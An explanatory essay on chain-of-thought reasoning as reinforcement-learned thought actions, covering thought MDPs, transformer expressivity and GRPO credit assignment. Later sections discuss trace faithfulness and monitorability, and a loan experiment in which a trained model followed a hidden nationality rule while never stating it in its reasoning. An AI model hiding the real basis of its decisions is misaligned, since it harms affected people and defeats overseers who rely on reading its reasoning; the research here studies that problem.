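# Chain-of-thought reasoning as learned mental action: what imagination-based reinforcement-learning agents do and do not teach about it

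## Background: actions that change only the agent's own state

Chain-of-thought reasoning is text that a language model writes before it answers. Developers now train models to produce it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more. In the simplest form of this training, only the answer earns reward. The reasoning changes only the text that the model reads next. One can therefore describe the model as an agent with two kinds of action: outputs, which something outside the model judges, and thought actions, which change only the agent's internal or written state.

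Older agents also took actions that changed only their own state. Some wrote notes to a small memory. *Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes others, called imagination-based agents, that tried out moves in a learned simulation before making them. Researchers can study the inner workings of such small agents, which is hard to do with a large language model, so it is useful to know which lessons also apply to language models.

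### Reinforcement learning with a cart

A cart on a line of five locations has to drive from the unloading point at one end to the loading point at the other, and then back. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, here the cart's position and whether it carries a load. The *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *reward* is a number the environment returns after each action, say 1 when the cart arrives back with its load and 0 otherwise. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

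The *value* of a state under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

v_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, act by π ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always drives the shortest route, a loaded cart one step from the unloading point has value 1. A loaded cart at the loading point, four steps from the unloading point, has value 0.9³, or about 0.73. An empty cart at the start is eight steps from its reward and has value 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

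A model-free learner can find a good policy through extensive trial and error. It cannot predict where an action will lead, so it tries actions and makes the ones that preceded reward more likely. When the reward comes only at the end, the learner has to estimate how much each earlier action contributed to it, which is the problem of credit assignment.

Planning instead requires a world model, which predicts what the environment will do after an action. The agent uses it to compare sequences of steps, called rollouts, before the cart moves. Pascanu and colleagues point out that the internal model AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used for planning worked very well because Go has clearly defined rules. An agent that has to learn its world model from experience will get parts of it wrong, and may then choose plans that look good only because of those mistakes.

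### How a language model learns to reason before it answers

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. An early step can influence a later one only through the tokens it adds to the text.

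*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language, and shows that writing one can help a model answer correctly. One test question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the worked example in its prompt gave only the answer. When the example also included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

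Two of their control experiments help explain the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as with no steps, so extra tokens alone did not help. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. These tests used only prompting, on models from 2022, but they suggest that the steps helped through their content and because they came before the answer.

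Wei and colleagues did not change the model's weights, but in *DeepSeek-R1* the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model to reason and published the method. The purest version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starts from a pretrained model and a template that asks for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. For each question, the model writes 16 complete outputs. A rule-based program checks the answers by comparing mathematical results with the known solution or running code against test cases. The model is rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to the tag format. This is called an outcome reward because the program does not assess the reasoning, whereas a process reward would score the intermediate steps.

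Each output i then receives an advantage, a measure of how it did compared with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose all 16 outputs follow the format and four of them are correct. Each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct outputs and lowers it for those in the twelve wrong ones, with a cap on the size of the change and a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the answer reward gives every output an advantage of zero and so doesn't change the model.

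Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, by DeepSeek's own measurement. The outputs also grew much longer, although longer outputs received no extra reward.

### What makes a reasoning token an action

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines thinking as actions that neither produce reward directly nor affect the environment, but that lead the agent to act in ways that earn more reward later. It formalizes this as the thought MDP. The apple problem shows why a reasoning token fits the definition. The model's policy produced the token "3". Nobody grades that 3, but the next line of the sum depends on it. If the model had written 4, the same addition would have produced 10.

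The agent's workspace is the text so far, which thought actions write to and later decisions depend on. The trace is the full reasoning text before the answer. Whether a token counts as a thought depends on its position. For example, a 9 in the trace is a thought action, but if the model writes it inside the answer tags, it is an output that the checker will read. A search query sent to a website is not a thought action, even in the middle of the reasoning, because the website sends something back.

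The claim that reasoning "earns nothing by itself" is only approximately true of the DeepSeek models. R1-Zero gets some reward for placing its tags properly, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model applies to its whole output, including the reasoning. In the released model, DeepSeek-R1, more of the rewards applied to the reasoning. Because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its traces, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, accepting slightly worse performance for readability. In a later stage, a learned reward model for harmlessness evaluated the entire response, including the reasoning, while the one for helpfulness judged only the final summary. R1-Zero is therefore close to a pure case of thought actions under outcome reward, but many production models may not be. Anyone who claims that a model's reasoning is "unrewarded" has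 to specify which rewards the developer used.

### Earlier internal actions

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) studies a harder version of the cart problem, in which the cart cannot see whether it is loaded. A middle location looks the same on the way out and on the way back, so a policy that uses only the current observation cannot determine which way to go. The agent therefore has one bit of memory, which it reads along with its observation, and two extra actions that set and clear the bit. A good policy sets the bit at the unloading point, drives right while it stays set, clears it at the loading point and drives left. Setting or clearing the bit takes a time step but does not move the cart or bring any reward.

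Both learning algorithms found the shortest solution in most runs. A second version of the task added another loading point, which brought a punishment. In that version, SARSA penalized every action along the way equally and failed to settle on a good policy. VAPS penalized the bad choice more and came consistently close to the best policy. So even with a single bit, the method of credit assignment could determine whether the agent learned a good policy.

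Related designs go back to the early 1990s. *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to simulated robots and navigation. An optimiser chose memory contents that would make later actions easier, and the policy learned to write them. In *The act of remembering* (2020), however, two standard algorithms could not learn to use a one-bit memory consistently. One reason given is that the agent can write anything to the memory, regardless of what has happened, and so change its own picture of its situation.

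*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended this scheme to language by enlarging the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't change the environment or return an observation. The agent adds it to the context it reads at the next step. A Wikipedia search, by contrast, belongs to A and returns sentences from a page. The cart had two extra actions to learn, but L is unlimited, and Yao and colleagues note that learning in such a space requires strong language priors. A language prior is the distribution over text that a model learns in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. They mostly relied on that prior directly, prompting a frozen model with a few human-written examples, whereas DeepSeek later used reward to train the thoughts.

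### Valid, faithful, monitorable

Once thoughts consist of sentences, people can read them, and it is easy to run together several things that one might want from them.

A trace is valid if its written steps form a correct derivation of the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a word problem that requires adding the number of salivary glands in each manatee, which is 21, to another quantity. The number of manatees in each salt marsh is also 21. A trace that adds the manatees instead of the glands reaches the right total by a wrong step, and a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

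Researchers noticed the problem early. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that two were right by coincidence. Yao and colleagues sampled correct chain-of-thought answers to questions about facts from Wikipedia and found that 14% relied on invented facts or reasoning. Both samples are small and come from models whose reasoning was not trained with reinforcement learning.

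A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Anthropic tested for this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. If the hint decides the answer and the trace derives that answer without mentioning the hint, the trace is unfaithful, even if every line of the derivation is correct. A trace can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model adds the wrong quantity and writes down that it did so.

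Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for measuring monitorability instead. The hint test is a substitute whose quality is disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Results also depend heavily on the kind of hint, so a single faithfulness percentage for a model means little without a description of the hints used. According to the literature review in *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

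*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is about to do harm. It therefore depends partly on the abilities of the monitor, which may be a person or another model. The paper gives the example of a faithful output in French, which a monitor that knows no French can't use even though all the information may be there. A trace can also omit much of what went on inside the model and still be monitorable for cheating, as long as it contains the model's plan to cheat on a test.

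Their score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Emmons and colleagues instead assess legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer), two components of monitorability. Neither approach establishes that the reasoning is valid.

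### Open questions about learned thoughts

The same questions arise for the memory bit and the reasoning trace, but at very different scales. Training has to credit a reward at the end of an episode to the thoughts that helped earn it, and it is unclear how precisely it can do this when there are thousands of thoughts. A thought is useful if it improves what the agent does next, which may or may not require the thought to be true. Over long training, the contents of the workspace may stay readable or may drift into something that only the model can use. An agent that reads its own writing can also come to rely on its own errors, much as a planner can rely on a faulty world model.

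Evidence on these points comes from proofs about idealised agents, experiments on agents and transformers small enough to check step by step, and training runs on language models. For frontier systems, the evidence is largely what developers and outside evaluators choose to report, and few others can repeat their measurements.

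## A formal model in which thinking is an action

Under outcome reward, thinking takes time and brings no direct reward, so it is not obvious why a program that learns only from reward would start doing it. Hanna and Corrado asked when any agent, with or without language, would start thinking. Their answer is that it depends mostly on what the agent can do before training.

### The thought MDP

The cart's states S, actions A, rewards r and discount factor γ, together with the probability p of each next state, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, written ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. The thought MDP adds three parts:

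⟨S, A, p, r, γ, T, C, p_T⟩

T is the set of thought states, C is the set of thought actions, and p_T determines which thought state follows a thought action. The policy chooses one action from A or C based on the environment state s and the thought state τ.

An environment action a changes the environment state s according to p, yields reward r(s, a) and leaves the thought state τ unchanged. A thought action c changes τ according to p_T, yields zero reward and leaves s unchanged.

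The cart with one bit of memory used that bit to track something it could not see. In a thought MDP, the agent already sees everything relevant about the environment, and a thought can only change which behaviour its policy produces.

The proofs assume that thought transitions are deterministic. They also assume that no reward is negative, because an agent that expected a penalty could gain by thinking forever to put it off. Finally, they assume that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state, since otherwise it would sometimes have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.

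Hanna and Corrado also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which suits board games and text but not driving. They discount a thought as heavily as an action, but note that if a thought takes only 1/k as long, one could discount it by γ^(1/k) instead.

### Why an optimal policy never thinks

The first result is that no optimal policy for a thought MDP ever takes a thought action. The proof is by contradiction:

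1. Suppose an optimal policy takes a thought action in environment state s and thought state τ.
2. It can't go on thinking forever, because that would earn 0 when a positive reward is within reach. So after some number k of thoughts it arrives at a thought state τ* in which it acts.
3. Those k thoughts earned nothing and left the environment in s. The value of the starting point is therefore v(s, τ) = γ^k · v(s, τ*).
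4. Thought states have no effect on the environment or the reward. A different policy could behave in τ, from the outset, just as this one behaves in τ*. It would be worth v(s, τ*), which is more than γ^k · v(s, τ*) because γ is below 1.
5. The policy in step 1 was therefore not optimal.

The proof requires that the discount factor γ be below 1 and that the agent be able to adopt any policy. Neither can be assumed for a language model, because developers often train without discounting and a transformer can represent only some policies.

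### Why a learner may think anyway

A learner doesn't start with an optimal policy. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised method that alternates two steps. It first computes what the current policy π is worth in every state. Then, in every state, it switches to the action that would be best if the agent took it once and followed π afterwards. The values it compares are:

q(s, τ, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[v_π(s′, τ)] for an environment action a that leads to s′

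q(s, τ, c) = γ · v_π(s, τ′) for a thought action c that leads to τ′

Suppose π currently acts in (s, τ), and the improvement step replaces that action with the thought c. Then γ · v_π(s, τ′) must be greater than the value of every environment action, including π's current one, whose value is v_π(s, τ). So policy improvement replaces an action with a thought only if v_π(s, τ′) > v_π(s, τ), meaning that the existing policy has a higher value in the new thought state than in the current one.

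Suppose γ = 0.9 and the best the agent can do by acting now is worth 0.30. If one thought would take it to a state where its policy is worth 0.50, thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, so the agent thinks. If its policy there is worth only 0.33, thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.297, so the agent acts. The thought would still have improved its policy slightly, but not enough to make up for the delay.

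The same comparison determines when thinking should stop. After the first thought, the agent can act for 0.50. A second thought that leads to a state worth 0.60 is worth 0.54, so the agent thinks again. If the second thought leads only to a state worth 0.54, the thought is worth 0.486 and the agent acts. Tree search has no natural stopping point, and people usually let it run for as long as the application allows. Thinker, a 2023 agent, learned both to plan and to act, but it took a fixed number of planning steps per move, so it did not learn when to stop thinking.

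Hanna and Corrado therefore describe a thought as policy improvement applied to a single state. A planner also does this when it searches ahead from the current position and finds a better move than its policy alone would have produced. In their model, however, a thought switches the agent to a behaviour its policy already contains, without any search.

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, similarly treat a language model as an operator that improves its own thoughts. In their procedure, the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary and starts the next round from that summary. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, this beat a single long trace by 11% and 9% with the same number of tokens in sequence, although the parallel drafts used extra computation. They also warn that repetition alone doesn't guarantee progress, because a model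 told to try again may forget useful partial results and repeat its mistakes. The theorem is compatible with this warning, since it describes which thoughts training would keep, and most possible thoughts may improve nothing.

### The starting policy decides

If thinking only gives access to behaviours the agent already has, the starting policy is crucial. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten locations, a goal at the right-hand end and two thought states, τ₀ and τ₁. Under the initial policy, the agent always walks away from the goal in τ₀ and towards it in τ₁.

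After one round of policy iteration, an agent in τ₀ has learned to switch to τ₁ and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly when it is close to the goal but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks. The agent learns to walk directly from locations near the goal first, because it can skip thinking at a location once it has learned to do so at the next one along the route. As the proof predicts, thinking is useful early in learning and then disappears. If both thought states had started with the same bad policy, switching between them would not have helped.

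Policy iteration computes values exactly, whereas real training has to stumble on a reward before it can learn from it. For this case, Hanna and Corrado use the effective horizon, a measure of how hard a task is to learn by exploration, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). In a deterministic task where only reaching a goal earns reward, the effective horizon is at most

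1 + log_|A| ( log(2N) / p )

where |A| is the number of actions, N is the length of an episode, and p is a lower bound on the chance that the untrained policy reaches the goal from any state after any first action. A larger p makes the task easier.

Let p₀ be this chance in thought state τ₀, p₁ the chance in τ₁, and p_c the lowest probability with which the untrained agent has the thought that leads from τ₀ to τ₁. Thought actions lower the bound if p_c · p₁ > p₀. For example, if the agent finds the goal 0.1% of the time without the thought and 20% of the time after it, and has the thought 5% of the time, then p rises from 0.1% to 1%. This lowers only an upper bound on difficulty, so it does not guarantee faster learning. To meet the condition, the starting policy must supply both a helpful thought and a reasonable chance of having it.

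### Language generation as a thought MDP

To fit language generation into this model, Hanna and Corrado divide the text so far into two parts. The environment state is the question and the tokens that count as the response, and the thought state is the tokens that will not affect how anyone evaluates the response.

Thought transitions are then deterministic, because the program appends the chosen token. Rewards are non-negative if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Some developers use other values, such as the −1 that Madaan and colleagues gave for a wrong answer. With a discount, that penalty could encourage a model to delay. The third assumption holds only loosely, because a model that has begun its answer with the wrong digit usually can't take it back.

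The thought state also differs from the one in the corridor, where the agent could switch back and forth, because a language model can only add to its trace. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) point out that the state therefore grows without limit, and that the computation required grows with the square of its length. They propose having the model reason from a state of constant size.

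According to the theory, reinforcement learning will produce thinking if a model's existing policy does better after a thought. Hanna and Corrado tested whether this was true of 11 open models from five families by asking for the sum of five four-digit numbers, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In the "thinking" condition, the prompt continued with the partial sums 8599, 13536 and 20018, so that only 20018 + 6850 remained. Each model answered 1,000 prompts with the partial sums and 1,000 without.

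| Model | Accuracy without partial sums | Accuracy with partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 85.2% |

The other five models improved as well. But the researchers supplied the partial sums, which were always correct, so the test measures how much a good thought helps the model, not how often the model would produce one. In the terms of the previous result, it estimates p₀ and p₁ but not p_c. Read loosely, the result for Qwen2.5-7B implies that thinking would help exploration if the model wrote the correct partial sums unprompted more than about 5% of the time. That rate seems easy to reach, but the researchers didn't measure how often the model does this, and they didn't follow the test with reinforcement learning.

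### Thoughts without language

Hanna and Corrado trained an agent in a grid of 5 × 5 squares. The agent can move in four directions or output A, B or C, which do not change the grid. A stands for the task of going to the lower right corner, B for going to the upper left corner, and C for doing the first task and then the second.

The researchers first trained a small transformer to imitate a player that announced A or B at random moments and then walked to the matching corner. This stage did not include task C. The network learned that an A tends to precede a walk to the lower right, so it could start itself walking there by outputting A. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on task C, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They compared four agents, which differed in whether they had gone through the imitation stage and whether they were allowed to output the letters.

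The pretrained agent that could use the letters learned much faster than the others. Neither agent without pretraining learned the task at all, so the ability to think was useless without behaviours to trigger. The pretrained agent without letters began to learn, but slowly. Moves could also act as triggers, since after two or three steps down the network tended to keep heading for the lower right corner. But these sequences were harder to discover than a single letter.

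Thought actions made up about 30% of the successful agent's steps at first, but the share fell during training and settled near 15%, or about two thoughts in a 14-step episode. A trained agent output A, walked to the lower right corner, output B and walked to the upper left. This is good evidence that reward can teach an agent to use thoughts outside language, but the researchers had designed the pretraining so that the letters would work, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. The agent also kept using thoughts, although an optimal policy would have used none.

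### What a transformer cannot compute in one step

The proof that optimal policies never think treats a policy as a table that can assign any action to any state. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has to compute the action by passing the text through a fixed number of layers for each token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that because each layer works in parallel, the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another before the next token appears. If the model writes T intermediate tokens, it can carry out about T such steps.

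Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and describes every shuffle. A network can find where each cup ended up by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle, since each arrangement depends only on the previous one and the latest shuffle. If it writes nothing down, it has to combine all n shuffles within its fixed number of layers, however large n is.

Complexity theory makes this precise with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The cup problem is widely believed to lie outside TC⁰.

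Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the picture changes with the length of the trace, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a tighter limit for short traces:

| Thought tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
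| In proportion to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, including the cup problem |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task. A transformer receives the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, plus a starting point, and is rewarded for naming the end of the chain that contains that point. No transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one step if the standard conjectures hold, but a transformer with a single layer can do it almost perfectly by writing out each point along the way.

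So the best policy that such a network can represent is one that thinks. Step 4 of the earlier proof fails because the network needs the written points to work out the answer, so it can't behave before the thoughts as it would after them. Hanna and Corrado list agents with limited capacity as a subject for future work, but they mean agents that forget skills, which is a different limit from computation per token.

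This explains why a reasoning model might keep thinking after any amount of training, but the explanation has several gaps. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't explain why Qwen2.5-7B fails to add five four-digit numbers. They show what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove their positive results for a slightly idealised form of attention.

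Li and colleagues trained small transformers to see whether the difference appears in practice. On three tasks thought to be serial, including the composition of permutations, shallow networks succeeded with a trace, while networks without one needed great depth or failed. For parity, which is in TC⁰, one layer was enough without a trace. Thinking may therefore be permanent for some tasks and temporary for others, as it was in the corridor. Whether it is permanent also depends on the architecture. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, which a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmically many thought tokens probably cannot do.

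### How many thoughts a problem needs

The discount favors stopping early, but some problems need a minimum amount of thinking because the network can do only limited computation per token. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves minimum trace lengths using a model of how much information can flow through a transformer. In this model, wherever the input is split into two parts, the network can use only a fixed-size summary of the first part and a fixed number of its individual tokens to produce each new token.

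Under this limit, three problems need a number of thought tokens at least proportional to the length of the input: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding three numbers that sum to zero in modular arithmetic, and deciding whether a path connects two points. If the trace is too short, the network cannot distinguish some pair of inputs with different correct answers at any step, so it writes the same trace and answer for both and gets at least one wrong.

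The first problem needs only a single majority gate, which makes it one of the easiest in TC⁰, but here it requires a long trace. Whether a thought is necessary therefore depends on which theoretical limit better describes real transformers. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input on all three problems, and that accuracy fell substantially when they set the reasoning budget too low. Frontier models often used many more tokens than the minimum, so their traces could be shorter.

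Problems that need more than a linear number of thoughts may well exist, but proofs are scarce. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), proving this for a particular algorithmic problem would also prove that ordinary computers need more than linear time to solve it, and such proofs have been extremely difficult to find even for very hard problems.

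### Training without a discount

With a discount of 0.9 per token, the delay would outweigh the benefit of most reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's improvement from 5% to 96% would justify at most 27 thought tokens. The group-based training described for DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives every token of an output the same advantage, however late the reward arrives, which is equivalent to no discounting (γ = 1).

With γ = 1, step 3 of the proof gives v(s, τ) = v(s, τ*), so there is no contradiction. An optimal policy may think for any length of time, as long as it eventually answers. The thought that led from 0.30 to 0.33 is now worth having, because any gain is enough. Once more thinking brings no gain, answering and continuing to think earn the same reward, at least until the model reaches its length limit.

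Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can earn almost the full reward in their chain task while writing arbitrarily long traces. It mostly steps backwards along the chain and only occasionally forwards, but eventually reaches the end. Training does not have to find such a policy, however. In their simplified setting, the model learned to walk straight to the end when enough training examples started close to it. Without those examples, the policy barely changed, even after exponentially long training. The reward alone permits needless thoughts, but the starting policy and the training examples also affect what the model learns.

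*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when developers bring back a very small discount by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The paper proves that, for a finite set of available policies, if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one with the shortest traces among the most accurate. If the agent can adopt any policy, the best one is to answer immediately. For a transformer, the best policy may still produce a long trace, because the policies with shorter traces are less accurate.

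The discount factor γ can change which policy training favours. Suppose one policy is right 60% of the time after 1,000 reasoning tokens and another is right 50% of the time after 200. At γ = 0.9999 their discounted values are 0.54 and 0.49, so training favours the more accurate policy. At γ = 0.999 the values are 0.22 and 0.41, so training favours the one that reasons for fewer tokens.

In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, a discount cut Qwen2.5-7B's average response on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. On the harder MATH problems, the average length fell from 491 tokens to 385 and accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. For each model, they chose the discount that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy in training, so the results show that a suitable value exists. On a smaller model, stronger discounts reliably shortened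 the responses but could make them less accurate.

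## How one final reward reaches each reasoning token

A trace may contain thousands of tokens, and under outcome reward, training adjusts the probability of every one of them using a single number given at the end. The quality of these adjustments determines which reasoning steps the model learns to repeat.

### From the policy gradient to GRPO

Let π_θ be a language model with weights θ, and let J(θ) be the average reward it earns. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give the standard formula for that direction, the policy gradient:

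∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here s_t is the text so far and a_t is the next token. ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction of weight change that most increases the probability of writing that token after that text. The advantage A determines how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if A is negative.

With no discount and no reward before the end, the advantage has a simple form:

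A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, V(s) is the model's chance of answering correctly when it continues from text s. A token's true advantage is therefore the change it makes to that chance. In the apple problem, suppose the model answers correctly 60% of the time once it has written "23 − 20 =". If the chance rises to 95% after a 3 and drops to 5% after a 4, the 3 has an advantage of +0.35 and the 4 has an advantage of −0.55.

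Nobody knows these chances in advance, so a training method has to estimate them. DeepSeek's method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes one estimate for the whole output. Every token in output i receives the same advantage A_i, which is the output's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For a group of G outputs, the program then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model:

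(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_{i,t} A_i , clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i )

In this formula, |o_i| is the number of tokens in output i, and ρ_{i,t} is the current probability of token t in that output divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that clipping stops a token with a positive advantage from contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1+ε, and a token with a negative advantage once it falls below 1−ε.

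Suppose four traces earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation as √(k/N · (1 − k/N)) for k correct outputs out of N. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a trace gets that trace's advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected in the first trace gets +1, and the correct steps in the second trace get −1 even if only the last line of arithmetic is wrong.

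### Side effects of the two divisions

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in each of GRPO's divisions. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If seven of eight outputs are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The absolute advantages in this group add up to 5.3, compared with 8 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division narrows the relative gap but doesn't reverse it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes nearly decided questions as the ones that count most, which is true of the single odd output but not of the group's total.

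For large groups, and ignoring clipping, GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p instead of p itself, where p is the chance of a correct answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) takes this exact result from earlier work. A small improvement on a question with p = 0.01 therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement at p = 0.5.

Dividing by the number of tokens weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. With an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.002 in a wrong 500-token output but only −0.0002 in a wrong 5,000-token output. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer, which many readers had attributed to better reasoning. The paper's corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

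### Why long traces make the signal noisy

The true advantages in a trace add up to the final reward minus V(s₀) = p, the chance of success at the start, because the values in between cancel. The advantages are uncorrelated, so their squares add up, on average, to the variance of the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, that variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. In a trace of T tokens, the typical (root-mean-square) advantage of a token is therefore at most 0.5/√T.

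Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a length of about 500 tokens for school mathematics traces and an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME. The limits on the typical signal per token are then 0.022 and 0.0033. If half the outputs are correct, GRPO gives every token +0.5 or −0.5 before dividing by the standard deviation. This estimate is right on average, but for the longer traces the noise is about 150 times the typical signal. To reduce the noise to the size of the signal, training would have to sample the same choice about once for every token in the trace, or 23,000 times.

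GRPO works even though a model rarely faces exactly the same choice twice. One reason is that similar choices in different questions share the same weights, so the evidence accumulates across them. Another is that a few steps carry most of the credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how much each step changed the chance of success on competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. In one of their examples, a single step supplied the key insight, and the model always reached the right answer from there. The effect of a step that raises the chance of success by 0.4 is clear after a handful of samples, but an effect of 0.003 may never be.

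### The vestigial reasoning argument

GRPO reinforces everything in a correct output, so it might reinforce useless text as well. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argues that models keep patterns of reasoning that accompanied success in training even when the answer no longer depends on them. It describes explicit reasoning and direct computation as competing ways to earn the reward. Once the network can find the answer directly from the prompt, writing out the real reason brings no extra reward, and the model keeps writing whatever it was writing at that stage. The post presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that significant parts of it may be wrong.

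Its main evidence is a loan experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which describes its results as preliminary. Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess loan applications that stated each applicant's age, sex, nationality, education, job, income and expenses. The prompt asked whether the applicant was likely to repay, but the model was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

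The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in summaries of the application. When two applications differed only in nationality, the model treated a $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a high risk for the American.

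The researchers then interfered with the trace:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The model writes its own trace | 99.5% of decisions follow the rule |
| The model must answer at once, with the original prompt | 73.6% follow the rule |
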